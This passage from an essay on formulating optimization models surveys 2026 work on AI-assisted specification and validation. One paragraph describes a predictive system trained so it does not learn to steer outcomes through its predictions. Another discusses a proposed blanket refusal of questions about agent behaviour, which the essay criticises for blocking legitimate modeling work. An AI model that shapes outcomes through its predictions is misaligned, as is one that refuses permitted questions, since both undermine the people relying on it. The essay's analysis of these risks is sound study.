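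- **Consequence invariance.** The training never rewards or penalizes the estimator for what happens as a result of its predictions. It therefore shouldn't learn to make predictions that bring about one outcome instead of another.

Such a system could help with formulation in ways that a solver that knows nothing about people can't. A modeler could ask it how likely shops are to buy 60 stools, or how many families would object to a 7:15 start. It would have the kind of knowledge that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, so its safety would depend on whether the training kept it from acquiring goals. Fornasiere and colleagues say much of the work remains, including finding a reliable way to ask what would happen if the system gave a different answer.

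They also suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents behave, partly to prevent misuse. Taken literally, that rule would exclude the question about the shops and many others that modelers need to answer. Approved users might have fuller access, but predicting how many families would object to a schedule still would not settle whether the school district should adopt it.

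### Specification as an engineering discipline

Software engineers now face a similar division of labor, because AI can write a program once somebody has specified what it should do. *The Specification Paradox* (August 2026) argues that this moves effort from writing programs to specifying and validating them. It also points out that software can match its specification and still be wrong for the problem it was meant to solve. In an optimization model, this would be a silent formulation error.

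In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) considers validation the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. He proposes using brief interactions and examples, such as tests, to help users judge it. Modelers do much the same when they show clients draft schedules.

In *The Missing Layer*, Satyam Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that specification for AI agents is not yet an engineering discipline. They find no shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining specifications or procedures for changing them. One of their example specifications, for software that advises doctors on doses, requires a source for every recommendation, blocks drugs that conflict with a patient's allergies, and names the committee responsible for the rules. In a production model, a similar record of who set each limit might have exposed the expired supplier minimum sooner.

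Their first principle is that the people who understand a field should be able to write its specifications themselves. Experience in operations research suggests this will be difficult. Algebraic modeling languages made models much easier to read and change, but mainly for people who already knew algebra. Beginners failed at textbook exercises even after passing a course. A language model could now do more of the translation, but a clerk would still need some way to tell whether the result was right.

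Kumar and Jha are building a prototype for agents that load data into company databases, and have not yet reported any measured results. They chose this field because engineers had worked out many of its rules over decades, such as the rule that each customer must have exactly one current record. The prototype may therefore show how well a computer can enforce rules that experts already know, but it will be a weaker test of whether a computer can find rules that nobody has written down.

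*Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) describes how a human designer and an AI divided the work of building a simulation. The designer decided what the system was for and set its main rules. The paper reports that the AI often proposed detailed consistency checks that were correct and useful. In the workshop, an AI might similarly suggest that the hours used cannot exceed the hours available, while the owner decides whether a steady week for the finishers is worth giving up some profit.
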